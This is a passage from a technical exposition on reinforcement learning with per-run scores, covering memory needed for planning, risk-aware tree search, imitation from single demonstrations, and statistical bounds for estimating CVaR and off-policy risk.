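$$V_h(s,c) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s',\,c+e_{s,a}), \qquad V_{H+1}(s,c)=F(c/H),$$

where $e_{s,a}$ adds one visit to the pair $(s,a)$. Two histories with the same counts, current state and step number have the same possible futures and the same possible final scores, so nothing is lost by treating them alike. In the task with three states and two actions, 20 steps can produce only 53,130 different count vectors.

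Discounting removes this saving. In their paper on online planning, Santos and colleagues keep a running occupancy, which grows by $\gamma^t$ at the pair visited $t$ steps after the start. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first visit adds 1, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81, so the order can be recovered from the totals. They prove that each combination of state and running occupancy corresponds to exactly one history. This can fail at special discount factors. At $\gamma\approx0.618$, where $1=\gamma+\gamma^2$, visiting pair A once and then pair B twice gives the same totals as visiting B once and then A twice. The agent loses nothing, because both histories have the same effect on the final score. The running occupancy is more practical than a growing list because it has a fixed length and is easy to update, but it can take as many values as there are histories.

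### Scores that need less memory

A summary of the past is sufficient if the agent can update it at each step from the current state and action, and can compute the final score from the summary's last value. The table applies this test to a task with three states, two actions and 20 steps. The last column gives the maximum number of distinct values the summary can take at the end of a run.

| Score | Sufficient summary | Values |
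|---|---|---|
| Any score at all | The full history | 3.7 quadrillion |
| Closeness to an expert's discounted state-action frequencies | Running occupancy | 3.7 quadrillion |
| Closeness to an expert's undiscounted state-action frequencies | Count for each pair | 53,130 |
| Evenness of the state visits | Count for each state | 231 |
| A utility of two returns, with rewards of 0 or 1 | Two running totals | 441 |
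| A utility of one return, with rewards of 0 or 1 | One running total | 21 |
| Number of different states visited | Which states the run has visited | 7 |
| Whether the run reaches state A before state B | Which of the two came first, if either | 3 |
| Whether every step succeeds | Whether any step has failed | 2 |

A designer can therefore save much computation through the choice of score. Dropping the discount factor shrinks the memory for an imitation score by a factor of about 70 billion in this task, and scoring only the states shrinks it further. Tracking counts still becomes impractical in large tasks. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves has 400 state-action pairs, and the number of possible count vectors grows very quickly with the length of the run.

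### Why the agent cannot drop the memory

A fixed schedule of actions can replace memory when the environment adds no randomness, as in the three-state chain. To prove that memory is necessary in general, Santos and colleagues use an example with a random start. In a shortened, three-step version, the run starts in a left or a right room with equal probability, passes through a middle room, and then enters whichever side room the agent chooses. The cost is the sum of the squared visit frequencies of the two side rooms, so it is lowest when the run visits both.

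An agent that remembers where it started goes to the other side, so every run costs 2/9. A Markovian agent in the middle room cannot base its choice on where it started. Whatever probability it gives to each side, it returns to the starting room in half of its runs, and those runs cost 4/9 each. Its average cost is therefore 1/3, even if its policy can also depend on the step number.

Santos and colleagues also prove that planning for a single run is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such task in polynomial time. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target $k$. The agent passes through one state for each number and either includes the number or skips it. The cost is the squared difference between the total and $k$, so it can reach zero only if such a subset exists. The task is hard even though the cost is smooth and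 convex and the agent's actions have deterministic effects. A running total is enough to summarize the trajectory here, and the recursion is fast when the numbers are small integers. The hard cases have large numbers, which can produce enormously many different totals.

### Planning one decision at a time

A run passes through only a tiny fraction of the possible histories, so an agent can wait until it reaches a situation before working out what to do there. Santos and colleagues do this with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that builds a tree of possible futures by simulation. Before each real action, the planner repeats four steps:

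1. From the current state and running occupancy, follow promising actions down the tree, drawing each next state from a simulator.
2. On reaching a situation with an untried action, add that action to the tree.
3. Finish the simulated run with random or rule-of-thumb actions and compute its score.
4. Record the score at every point of the tree that the simulation passed through.

After a set number of simulations, the agent takes the action that looks best and simulates again from the state it reaches. With 100 decisions and 4,000 simulations for each, one run takes 400,000 simulations, far fewer than the number of possible histories.

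As the number of simulations per decision grows, the planner's choices converge to the optimal ones for runs of $H$ steps. If the real task never ends, scoring only the first $H$ steps adds at most $8L\gamma^H$ to the loss, where $L$ limits how fast the score can change with the frequencies. For squared distance, Santos and colleagues use $L=4$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=100$ the extra loss is below 0.001.

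The experiments compared tree search with random actions and with the best policy for the infinite-trials objective, $F(d)$. Three of the environments are standard test problems: crossing a frozen lake, driving a taxi, and getting an underpowered car up a hill. Each figure in the table is an average cost over ten runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Random actions | Best policy for $F(d)$ | Tree search |
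|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, small environment | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Exploration, frozen lake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, small environment | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, frozen lake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Worst of three cost functions, small environment | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

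Tree search had the lowest cost in every task except taxi imitation, where it tied. The experiment does not show how close tree search came to the best possible policy, which nobody can compute for the larger environments. The table also leaves out that tree search needs a simulator and thousands of simulated runs before every action, while the policy for $F(d)$, once computed, acts immediately.

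### Avoiding the worst runs

The same approach works for a risk measure of the single-run scores, such as the entropic risk measure that Santos and colleagues use in their risk-aware paper. The enlarged state stays the same because it already determines the final score.

The planner also changes very little. Let $x$ be a state together with its running occupancy, $N(x)$ the number of simulations that have passed through it, and $N(x,a)$ the number that took action $a$ there. If those runs ended with scores $F_1, F_2, \dots$, the simulation next tries the action that maximizes

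$$-\frac1\beta\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N(x,a)}\sum_{i=1}^{N(x,a)}e^{-\beta F_i}\Big)+\theta_h\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{N(x)}}{N(x,a)}}.$$

Santos and colleagues state the rule for costs. The first term is the entropic risk measure of the scores seen so far, whereas ordinary tree search uses their mean. The second is a bonus that is larger for actions tried less often, scaled by a constant $\theta_h$. After 10,000 simulations, the bonus is $\theta_h$ for an action tried 100 times and $0.14\,\theta_h$ for one tried 5,000 times. The planner tries every action once before using the rule.

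Suppose one action has scored −0.1 nine times and −0.8 once, and another has always scored −0.2. Without the bonus, the first action is worth −0.197 at $\beta=1$, slightly better than the second. At $\beta=10$ it is worth −0.57, so the planner chooses the second.

Let $\hat V_n$ be the entropic risk measure of the scores of the first $n$ simulations from the start of the run. Santos and colleagues prove that, for suitable constants $\theta_h$,

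$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n]=\max_\pi \mathrm{ERM}_\beta\big(F(\hat d_\tau)\big),$$

where the maximum covers all history-dependent policies. The parameter $\beta$ is the same at every step, unlike in the recursion for discounted returns, because the only payment comes at the end and discounting affects just the weight of each visit.

The theorem relies on an earlier analysis of ordinary returns by Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The error in that analysis shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but its bound contains the factor $e^{2\beta R}$ when costs lie between $-R$ and $R$. At $\beta=10$ and $R=1$, this factor is about 490 million. In a test where a robot packs groceries, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 25 still reduced crushed or spilled items from 40 to 7 over 500 episodes, with 5,000 simulations per decision. A tree search that tracks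 the cost so far, which Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues adapted from work by Hayes and colleagues, crushed or spilled 5 at $\beta=25$, so the method with the proof did not perform better in this test.

### Imitation and exploration on difficult ground

The main experiments with per-run scores use a 10-by-10 grid with 20 squares of difficult terrain. On each of those squares, the agent has a 10% chance of getting stuck, and then a 1% chance per step of getting free. In the imitation task, the agent should match the visits of a demonstration that covered the whole grid. The demonstrator never got stuck because the designers turned off that risk for it. An agent that retraced the route would finish without getting stuck only about once in eight attempts.

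Santos and colleagues ran the planner 128 times for each value of $\beta$, with 1,024 simulations per decision. The figures are costs.

| Task | $\beta$ | Mean cost | Worst of 128 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.81 |
| Imitation | 1 | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| Imitation | 500 | 0.192 | 0.44 |
| Exploration | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.93 |
| Exploration | 1 | 0.177 | below 0.93 |
| Exploration | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

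The paper's figures give the lowest $\beta$ for imitation as 0.002 instead of 0.02, but the objective is nearly risk-neutral at either value. From the lowest to the highest $\beta$, the worst imitation cost falls by almost half and the mean cost rises by about 80%. The mean is more reliable, since the worst cost comes from a single run. The improvement at $\beta=1$ could easily be chance, because when scores are this close together, using such a small $\beta$ is almost the same as taking the mean.

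The most cautious imitator matched the safe squares first, staying off difficult terrain for about 40 steps before visiting it. Santos and colleagues attribute this to discounting, which gives less weight to trouble that comes later. But discounting cannot be the whole reason, because an agent that gets stuck late also has fewer steps left to lose. In the exploration task, the most cautious agent explored less because it moved to one corner and avoided difficult terrain altogether.

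Such caution can greatly increase cost, as it did in another task where the agent collects two resources on a 5-by-5 grid and may lose everything to an enemy near the more valuable one. At $\beta=0.125$, the agent's mean cost was 0.16 and enemies defeated it in a few runs. At $\beta=8$, enemies never defeated it, but in 82% of runs it brought home nothing or only the less valuable resource, and its median cost was about 0.87.

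Very large values of $\beta$ also cause problems for the planner. With 1,024 simulations and $\beta=500$, the entropic estimate is always within 0.014 of the single worst result, so one bad simulation can rule out an action, even though it may have gone badly only because the planner was trying out a poor move later in the run. That result remains in the record, and if it is worse than the rest by 0.1, outweighing it would take about $e^{50}$ further simulations. The convergence theorem therefore cannot explain the behavior at $\beta=500$. The truncation bound is too loose to help, since with $\gamma=0.99$ and 99 steps it allows an extra loss of nearly 12, while the squared distance never exceeds 2. The evidence that the method reduces bad outcomes in these grids comes from the measured runs, which did not include a rival method for comparison.

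Santos and colleagues leave CVaR for future work, but the search over budgets used for returns also works here if $F$ replaces the return and ordinary tree search replaces the backward solution. The budget stays fixed throughout a run because the whole score arrives at the end. However, each budget needs its own tree search, and the agent must choose a budget before the run begins.

### Copying a lucky run

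A single recorded run reflects both the expert's decisions and chance in the environment. Santos and colleagues illustrate this with a four-state task. From the starting state, a safe action leads to one state, while a risky action leads either to a second state or to a trap. The demonstrator took the risky action twice, reaching the second state both times, and took the safe action every time after that. The resulting target puts about 19% of the discounted visits in the second state and none in the trap.

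To match the 19%, an agent has to take the same gamble, and if it lands in the trap, its visits will look nothing like the demonstration's. If it never gambles, it cannot match the 19% but can still match part of the rest. As $\beta$ rose, the planner's worst outcomes improved but its median outcome got worse.

Neither choice reproduces the demonstrator's attitude to risk, because the target records only the path the run took, not the other possible outcomes. If the target averaged many of the demonstrator's runs, it would include some time in the trap, but no single run could then match it exactly. Behavioural cloning avoids the problem because it copies the demonstrator's action, which was the same whether or not the gamble succeeded.

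### Learning in an unknown environment

Tree search needs a simulator. An agent without one has to learn from real runs, and it may receive only a single score at the end of each. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies an extreme case in which the score is just a label of good or bad, generated by an unknown model with a fixed set of parameters. It gives an algorithm with sublinear regret, meaning that the average gap per episode between its performance and the best policy's goes to zero.

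Mutti and colleagues carry this over to single-trial scores. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of $m$ known features of the visit frequencies, and that a planning oracle can find the best policy for any given environment. The regret after $K$ episodes then grows no faster than

$$m^{7/2}B^{3/2}H^2S\sqrt{AK},$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors, where $B$ limits the size of the weights. If the score is a known formula, it can serve as its own single feature. Even then, with $B=1$, 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the expression exceeds the largest possible regret for the first 16 million episodes. The oracle is a strong assumption too, since it has to solve the planning problem that is NP-hard in general. The result shows that unknown dynamics do not by themselves make learning hopeless, but it does not supply a practical algorithm.

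### Learning from recorded outcomes alone

Many datasets contain only finished attempts, each with a single result, such as whether a patient recovered or whether a proof was correct. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) ask how many of these attempts are needed to learn a good policy without further interaction.

Learning to maximize the total of hidden per-step rewards is feasible when each run's recorded result is a noisy measurement of that total. Ren and Xie's algorithm looks for per-step rewards whose sum predicts the recorded results, and it evaluates policies pessimistically where there is little data. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, it needs on the order of $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ recorded runs. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which the best policy visits any state-action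 pair more often than the recorded policy did. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can reduce the $H^4$ factor. When the data include the reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound is $H^3$. Comparisons between pairs of runs work nearly as well as numerical results.

The outlook is much worse for a score of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. A combination lock with $H$ binary digits shows why. In recordings of random attempts, each correct digit appears half the time, so $C$ is only 2. But just one attempt in $2^H$ opens the lock, and a failed attempt does not reveal which digits were wrong. Ren and Xie prove that with $n$ recordings, any learner's expected shortfall in the worst case is at least

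$$\tfrac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big).$$

Getting the shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 262,000 recordings for 20 steps and more than 270 billion for 40. Planning for this score requires remembering only whether any step has failed, so a score that needs almost no memory can still be practically impossible to learn from outcomes.

Treating the full history as the state turns any score into a sum of per-step rewards, but the barrier remains because the data must then cover whole histories instead of single state-action pairs. For the lock, this raises $C$ from 2 to $2^H$.

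Ren and Xie identify conditions under which learning takes only polynomially many recordings. The score must build up backwards from the end of the run through a rule of the form

$$R_h = a_h(r_h)\,R_{h+1} + b_h(r_h),$$

where $a_h$ lies between 0 and 1 and neither function changes too steeply with the reward. A further technical condition requires that some reward can account for any value the learner considers. Two coefficients must also stay moderate. The first, $\kappa$, is large if very different per-step rewards can produce almost the same outcomes in the data. The second, $\chi$, is large if they can produce almost the same targets in the generalized Bellman recursion.

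The lock fits the backward rule, with $a_h(r)=r$ and $b_h=0$, but its $\kappa$ is far too large. Two locks that differ in one digit assign different rewards to that digit in every recording but give different outcomes in only two of every $2^H$ attempts, so $\kappa$ is at least $2^{H-1}$. Recording success at each step would remove this problem, because the data would then reveal each digit separately.

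A moderate $\kappa$ is sufficient for learning but not necessary. When the score is a plain sum of rewards, $\kappa$ can be infinite, because moving 0.1 of reward from one step to another leaves every outcome unchanged. Yet Ren and Xie's first result shows that sums are learnable. Their lower bound also applies only to scores that the learner cannot calculate. In imitation with a known target, the learner can score any recorded run itself, so it needs the recordings only to learn how the environment behaves.

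## Testing whether a policy meets a trajectory-level objective

Policies produced by different methods can all be tested the same way. The tester runs the policy many times, scores each run, and combines the scores using a rule chosen beforehand.

### A test procedure

1. Before the first run, write down the score, the level $\alpha$, the number of deployed runs the result should cover, the number of test runs $n$, the confidence level, and how to draw the starting conditions.
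2. Freeze the policy. If it tracks a remaining budget, fix the initial budget too, and reset its memory before every run.
3. Run it $n$ times, drawing the starting conditions and all noise independently each time.
4. Score each trajectory separately. If the objective pools the frequencies of $m$ runs, score each batch of $m$.
5. Only then compute the average or the CVaR of the scores, with a confidence bound.

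Batches use up data quickly. If the objective pools 10 runs, 1,000 test runs give only 100 scores.

The bounds below assume that runs do not influence each other and that conditions stay the same. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, give two examples of testing that breaks these assumptions: continuing until enough runs have gone well, and testing a robot while the daylight fades. Treating parts of one run as separate runs also breaks them. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot does a series of jobs without a reset, notes that each job depends on the state the earlier ones left behind, so counting jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty.

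The simplest score is pass or fail. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a failure if it misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a policy cannot look safe by ending its runs early. If all $n$ runs pass, the failure rate is at most $1-\delta^{1/n}$ with confidence $1-\delta$. Showing with 90% confidence that a policy fails at most 5% of the time takes 45 runs without a failure, or 77 runs if the plan allows one failure. A tester who plans 45 runs but extends the test to 77 after one failure no longer has 90% confidence, because the option to extend raises the chance of approving a policy that fails exactly 5% of the time from 10% to 14.5%.

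Stopping an evaluation early requires a test designed to allow it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents one for comparing two robot policies. The test needed up to 70% fewer runs than fixed-size tests.

### Estimating CVaR from a sample

Sort the returns from lowest to highest, $G_{(1)} \le \dots \le G_{(n)}$. If $k=\alpha n$ is a whole number, the sample CVaR is the average of the $k$ lowest:

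$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)}.$$

If $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, the average of the lowest returns includes a fraction of the next lowest one. With $n=30$ runs at $\alpha=0.05$, $\alpha n$ is 1.5, so the average is the lowest return plus half the second lowest, divided by 1.5.

This estimate is too optimistic on average. It equals the largest value of $b-\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(b-G_i)_+$ over all budgets $b$. For any fixed budget, the expression is correct on average, but choosing the best budget for the sample can only raise it. If returns are uniform between 0 and 1, the true CVaR at level 0.05 is 0.025, while the estimate averages 0.048 with 20 runs, 0.030 with 100 and 0.0255 with 1,000. *Historical Simulation Systematically Underestimates the Expected Shortfall* (García-Risueño, 2025) reports the same bias in finance, where analysts often put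 past returns straight into the formula.

Averaging many estimates from small samples does not remove their bias. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) computes CVaR at level 0.1 from the worst two of 20 episodes, then averages over ten training iterations and five seeds. With uniform returns, each estimate would be 43% too high in expectation, and so would the average. The sample version of the entropic risk measure is also optimistic. A common remedy for such bias is the bootstrap, which estimates the bias by resampling the observed runs. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) points out that the bootstrap correction still understates risk, because the resampled data lack extreme outcomes that the original sample missed.

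Suppose a policy returns −100 in 1% of runs and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR at level 0.05 is −20. If the CVaR is estimated from 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that no failure occurs and the estimate is 0. The estimate is −20 with probability 37% and −40 or worse with probability 26%. With 1,000 runs, the estimate's standard deviation is still 6.3.

### Confidence bounds that assume little about the returns

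Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derive a bound from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of a return at or below $x$ exceeds the observed fraction by at most

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every $x$ at once. The worst distribution consistent with this takes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the runs from the top and moves it to the lowest possible return, $a$. If $\varepsilon<\alpha$, then

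$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\;\ge\;\frac1\alpha\Big[\varepsilon\,a+\int_0^{\alpha-\varepsilon}\hat F^{-1}(u)\,du\Big],$$

where $\hat F^{-1}$ gives the sample quantiles. The table shows how many runs this takes at $\alpha=0.05$ and 95% confidence.

| Test runs | Runs in the tail | Chance of missing a 1% failure entirely | Share of the tail that the bound sets to $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 37% | 100% |
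| 300 | 15 | 5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.004% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 500 | practically 0 | 24% |

Below 600 runs, the bound is simply the worst possible return.

An older bound, from *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (Brown, 2007), subtracts $R\sqrt{5\ln(3/\delta)/(\alpha n)}$ from the sample CVaR, where $R$ is the width of the range of possible returns. For 1,000 runs and returns between 0 and 1, it subtracts 0.64. If the 50 lowest returns are all 0.5, Brown's bound is below zero and the DKW bound is 0.11. If they are all 0.9, Brown's bound is tighter, at 0.26 compared with 0.20. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) confirms that neither is always the tighter lower bound, which is the bound that matters for safety. Brown's bound also requires a continuous return distribution.

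Both bounds need a known worst return. Without one, an outcome too rare to appear in any realistic test could lower the CVaR by any amount. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) instead assumes that extreme returns are very rare, which a tester usually cannot check. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, 2021) fits a standard curve for extreme values to the worst outcomes and extrapolates. This helps when few runs reach the tail, but the curve cannot account for a kind of failure that never occurred in the sample.

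### Tighter bounds

The DKW inequality uses the same error bound $\varepsilon$ across the whole distribution, although a sample estimates cumulative probabilities near 0 and 1 much more precisely than those near 1/2. For example, after 1,000 runs, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a new run being worse than all of them is at most 0.3%, but the DKW bound at the same confidence level is 3.9%.

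*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses the Berk–Jones statistic, which gives each ranked outcome its own margin, and drops the ranks that do not affect the tail. In a test on an image classifier with 500 samples, this method guaranteed that the average loss over the worst 10% was at most 0.419, compared with 0.971 for a DKW-type bound. The actual loss was about 0.21. Both guarantees had to hold for 500 candidate settings at once, which made them looser.

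Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, bound the CVaR of the next $m$ runs instead of the CVaR over infinitely many. If no two returns are equal, the $n$ test returns divide the range into $n+1$ intervals, and every way of distributing the $m$ future runs among the intervals is equally likely. The method draws many such distributions, sets each future run's return to the worst end of its interval, and computes the CVaR for each draw. The bound is a value that a fraction $1-\delta$ of these CVaRs meet or exceed.

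By the same reasoning, after $n$ test runs, the probability that at least one of the next $m$ runs is worse than every test run is $m/(n+m)$. After 1,000 test runs, that is about 2% for the next 20 runs and 50% for the next 1,000.

With 200 samples for calibration and 500 for testing, the average gap between the actual CVaR and the chosen limit on an image task was 0.08 for the new method and 0.33 for the truncated Berk–Jones bound. The new method's bound also applies to a fixed policy if its runs are independent and its returns have known limits, but Shi and colleagues tested it on classifiers, not on a policy.

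An inaccurate simulator adds an error that more runs cannot remove. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) studies samples from an approximate model. If the simulator's cumulative probabilities are wrong by up to $\eta$, $\varepsilon+\eta$ must replace $\varepsilon$ in the DKW bound. With $\eta=0.02$, even after infinitely many simulated runs, the bound must assume that 40% of the worst 5% of runs have the lowest possible return.

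### Testing an imitator

Pooling all runs before measuring a divergence can hide a complete failure. Suppose the expert is Z, which plays both coin actions in every run, and the learner is Y, which plays only one of them within a run. Each of Y's runs has a KL divergence of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ from an even split. Pooling 100 runs gives an average divergence of only about 0.005. This shrinks further as runs are added, so a larger test makes the wrong policy look closer to the expert.

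Scoring each run against the expert's average can also make a learner appear to match the expert better than the expert itself does. If the expert is X, which flips a coin at each step, its own runs average 0.35 on this score, while Z's runs score 0. A fairer test computes the same statistic for every expert run and every learner run, then compares the two distributions. X's score is 0 or 0.69 with equal probability, and neither Y nor Z reproduces that distribution. For a driver, the statistics could include travel time and the closest approach to another car.

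For returns, with $n$ runs from each side, the Wasserstein distance pairs the sorted values:

$$\hat W=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|G_{(i)}-G^E_{(i)}\big|.$$

The measured distance between two sets of runs is rarely zero, even when one policy copies the other perfectly. Two sets of 100 runs from Y differ by 0.11 on average, while the true distance between X and Y is 0.5. To check whether chance could explain a measured distance, one can mix the two sets of runs, split them at random many times and recompute the distance each time. If the original distance exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. A smaller distance does not prove that the policies match, especially when there are only a few expert runs.

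A learner can match the expert's returns and still behave differently. A broader check is to train a classifier to tell the learner's whole runs from the expert's, because its accuracy on new runs should stay near 50% if the learner is a good copy. The best classifier for telling X from Y is right 75% of the time.

### Errors to look for

Recursions that track a risk level can overstate the CVaR of the policies they produce, so the value from training is not enough to show that a policy meets its objective. The error is visible when that value is well above the CVaR estimated from test runs.

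*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) separates variation between training runs from variation between rollouts of one fixed policy. The two can get mixed up because "CVaR" can refer to either. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) uses it for the average performance of the worst training runs, which doesn't measure how a deployed policy performs in its worst rollouts.

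Pooling rollouts from different training seeds can confuse the risk of a single policy with differences between trained policies. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) computes CVaR from the worst 10% of 400 rollouts, 40 from each of ten training seeds. If one seed always returned 0 and the others always returned 1, the pooled CVaR would be 0, although nine of the ten policies never fail. A tail whose runs come mostly from one or two seeds suggests this error. Computing CVaR separately for each trained policy avoids it, but a claim about the training method still needs several seeds. In *CRAX* (2026), a safe-reinforcement-learning benchmark, confidence intervals narrowed by about three quarters when the number of seeds rose from two to five.

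Choosing a policy by its score on the test runs inflates that score. If ten policies all have returns uniform on [0, 1] and each is tested on 100 runs, the best of their sample CVaRs at level 0.05 averages about 0.056, more than double the true value of 0.025. The score then drops on new runs. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) picks the training checkpoint with the best CVaR and then evaluates it on 100 further episodes, so the selection doesn't bias the final figure. If new runs are impractical, dividing the failure probability $\delta$ by the number of candidates keeps the confidence bound valid.

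Choosing $\alpha$ after seeing the results can determine which policy scores higher. In the two-step gamble, at level 0.5, gambling only after a first reward of 0 has a higher CVaR than always playing safe, but at level 0.25 it has a lower one. Reporting CVaR at several levels makes such a reversal visible, and a DKW bound covers all of them at once. Vincent and colleagues call one policy better than another only if, for every threshold, its return is no more likely than the other's to fall at or below that threshold. Its CVaR is then at least as high as the other's at every level.

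**Comparing only with Markovian baselines** can hide a shortfall. In the same gamble at level 0.5, a new method with a CVaR of 1 would match the best policy that ignores the first reward, but the best achievable CVaR is 1.5. A comparison may have this problem if none of its policies can observe the reward collected so far. Adding a policy that tracks the remaining budget, or solving a small version of the task exactly, shows how far the method falls short.

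### Estimating risk from logged data

Sometimes testing a policy would be too dangerous, and the only data come from another policy, $b$. Importance sampling gives more weight to logged runs that the new policy $\pi$ would have been more likely to produce:

$$\hat F(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathbf 1[G_i\le t],\qquad w_i=\prod_{h}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid\tau_h)}{b(a_h\mid\tau_h)},$$

where the product runs over the steps of run $i$. The CVaR then follows from $\hat F$. The method assumes that the logging policy's probabilities are known and that it sometimes took every action the new policy would take. The environment must not have changed, and the log must include everything that influenced the actions. A doctor who reacts to a symptom missing from the log breaks the last condition. If $\pi$ tracks a budget, the logged rewards are enough to reconstruct it.

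Long runs make the weights very uneven. If the new policy is deterministic and the logged policy chose randomly between two actions at each step, only about one 20-step run in a million is usable. If the logged actions match the new policy's at 99% of steps, about 13% of 200-step runs match throughout. With 90% agreement, fewer than one in a billion do.

Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for large samples no method can guarantee an error in CVaR that shrinks faster than

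$$\frac{R}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E[w^2]}{n}},$$

up to a constant. In the 20-step example, $\mathbb E[w^2]$ is about a million, so a million logged runs are worth roughly one direct test run.

Alternatively, one can learn a model of the environment from the log and calculate the new policy's return distribution in it. This avoids the weights, but errors in the model bias the result by an unknown amount. Huang and colleagues combine the model with the weights in a *doubly robust* estimator, which starts from the model's prediction and corrects it at each step using weighted data. The estimated distribution is correct on average even if the model is wrong, and it varies less if the model is good. The CVaR calculated from it can still be biased.

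They tested it on a cliff-walking task and a diabetes simulator, both with 200 steps and a logging policy that mixed the target policy with random actions. The doubly robust estimators had lower error than importance sampling in both, though the model alone could do better with very little data. The published error guarantee remains weak because it contains the largest single-step weight raised to the power $H$, which is again about a million for a weight of 2 and 20 steps.

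Guarantees are much stronger when each run has only one decision. For this setting, *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Leqi and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error of many risk measures at once, and *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends the approach to choosing a policy. For longer tasks, *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) learns return distributions from individual logged transitions, which avoids multiplying importance weights over a whole run. It evaluates policies that apply one fixed rule to the current state, so if a policy depends on a budget, the state must include it. The log must also cover the budgets that the new policy would reach.

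Logged data can therefore rule out poor candidates, but for long tasks they seldom replace a direct test. After deployment, every new run adds evidence. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) checks a reported CVaR as outcomes arrive. It uses a first batch of outcomes to bound the VaR, then keeps a running measure of the evidence against the reported CVaR, counting only evidence that holds for every VaR within those bounds. The measure starts at no more than 1. If the reported risk is correct and the outcomes are independent, the probability that the measure ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the operator can check it after every run and stop the policy as soon as it reaches 20.
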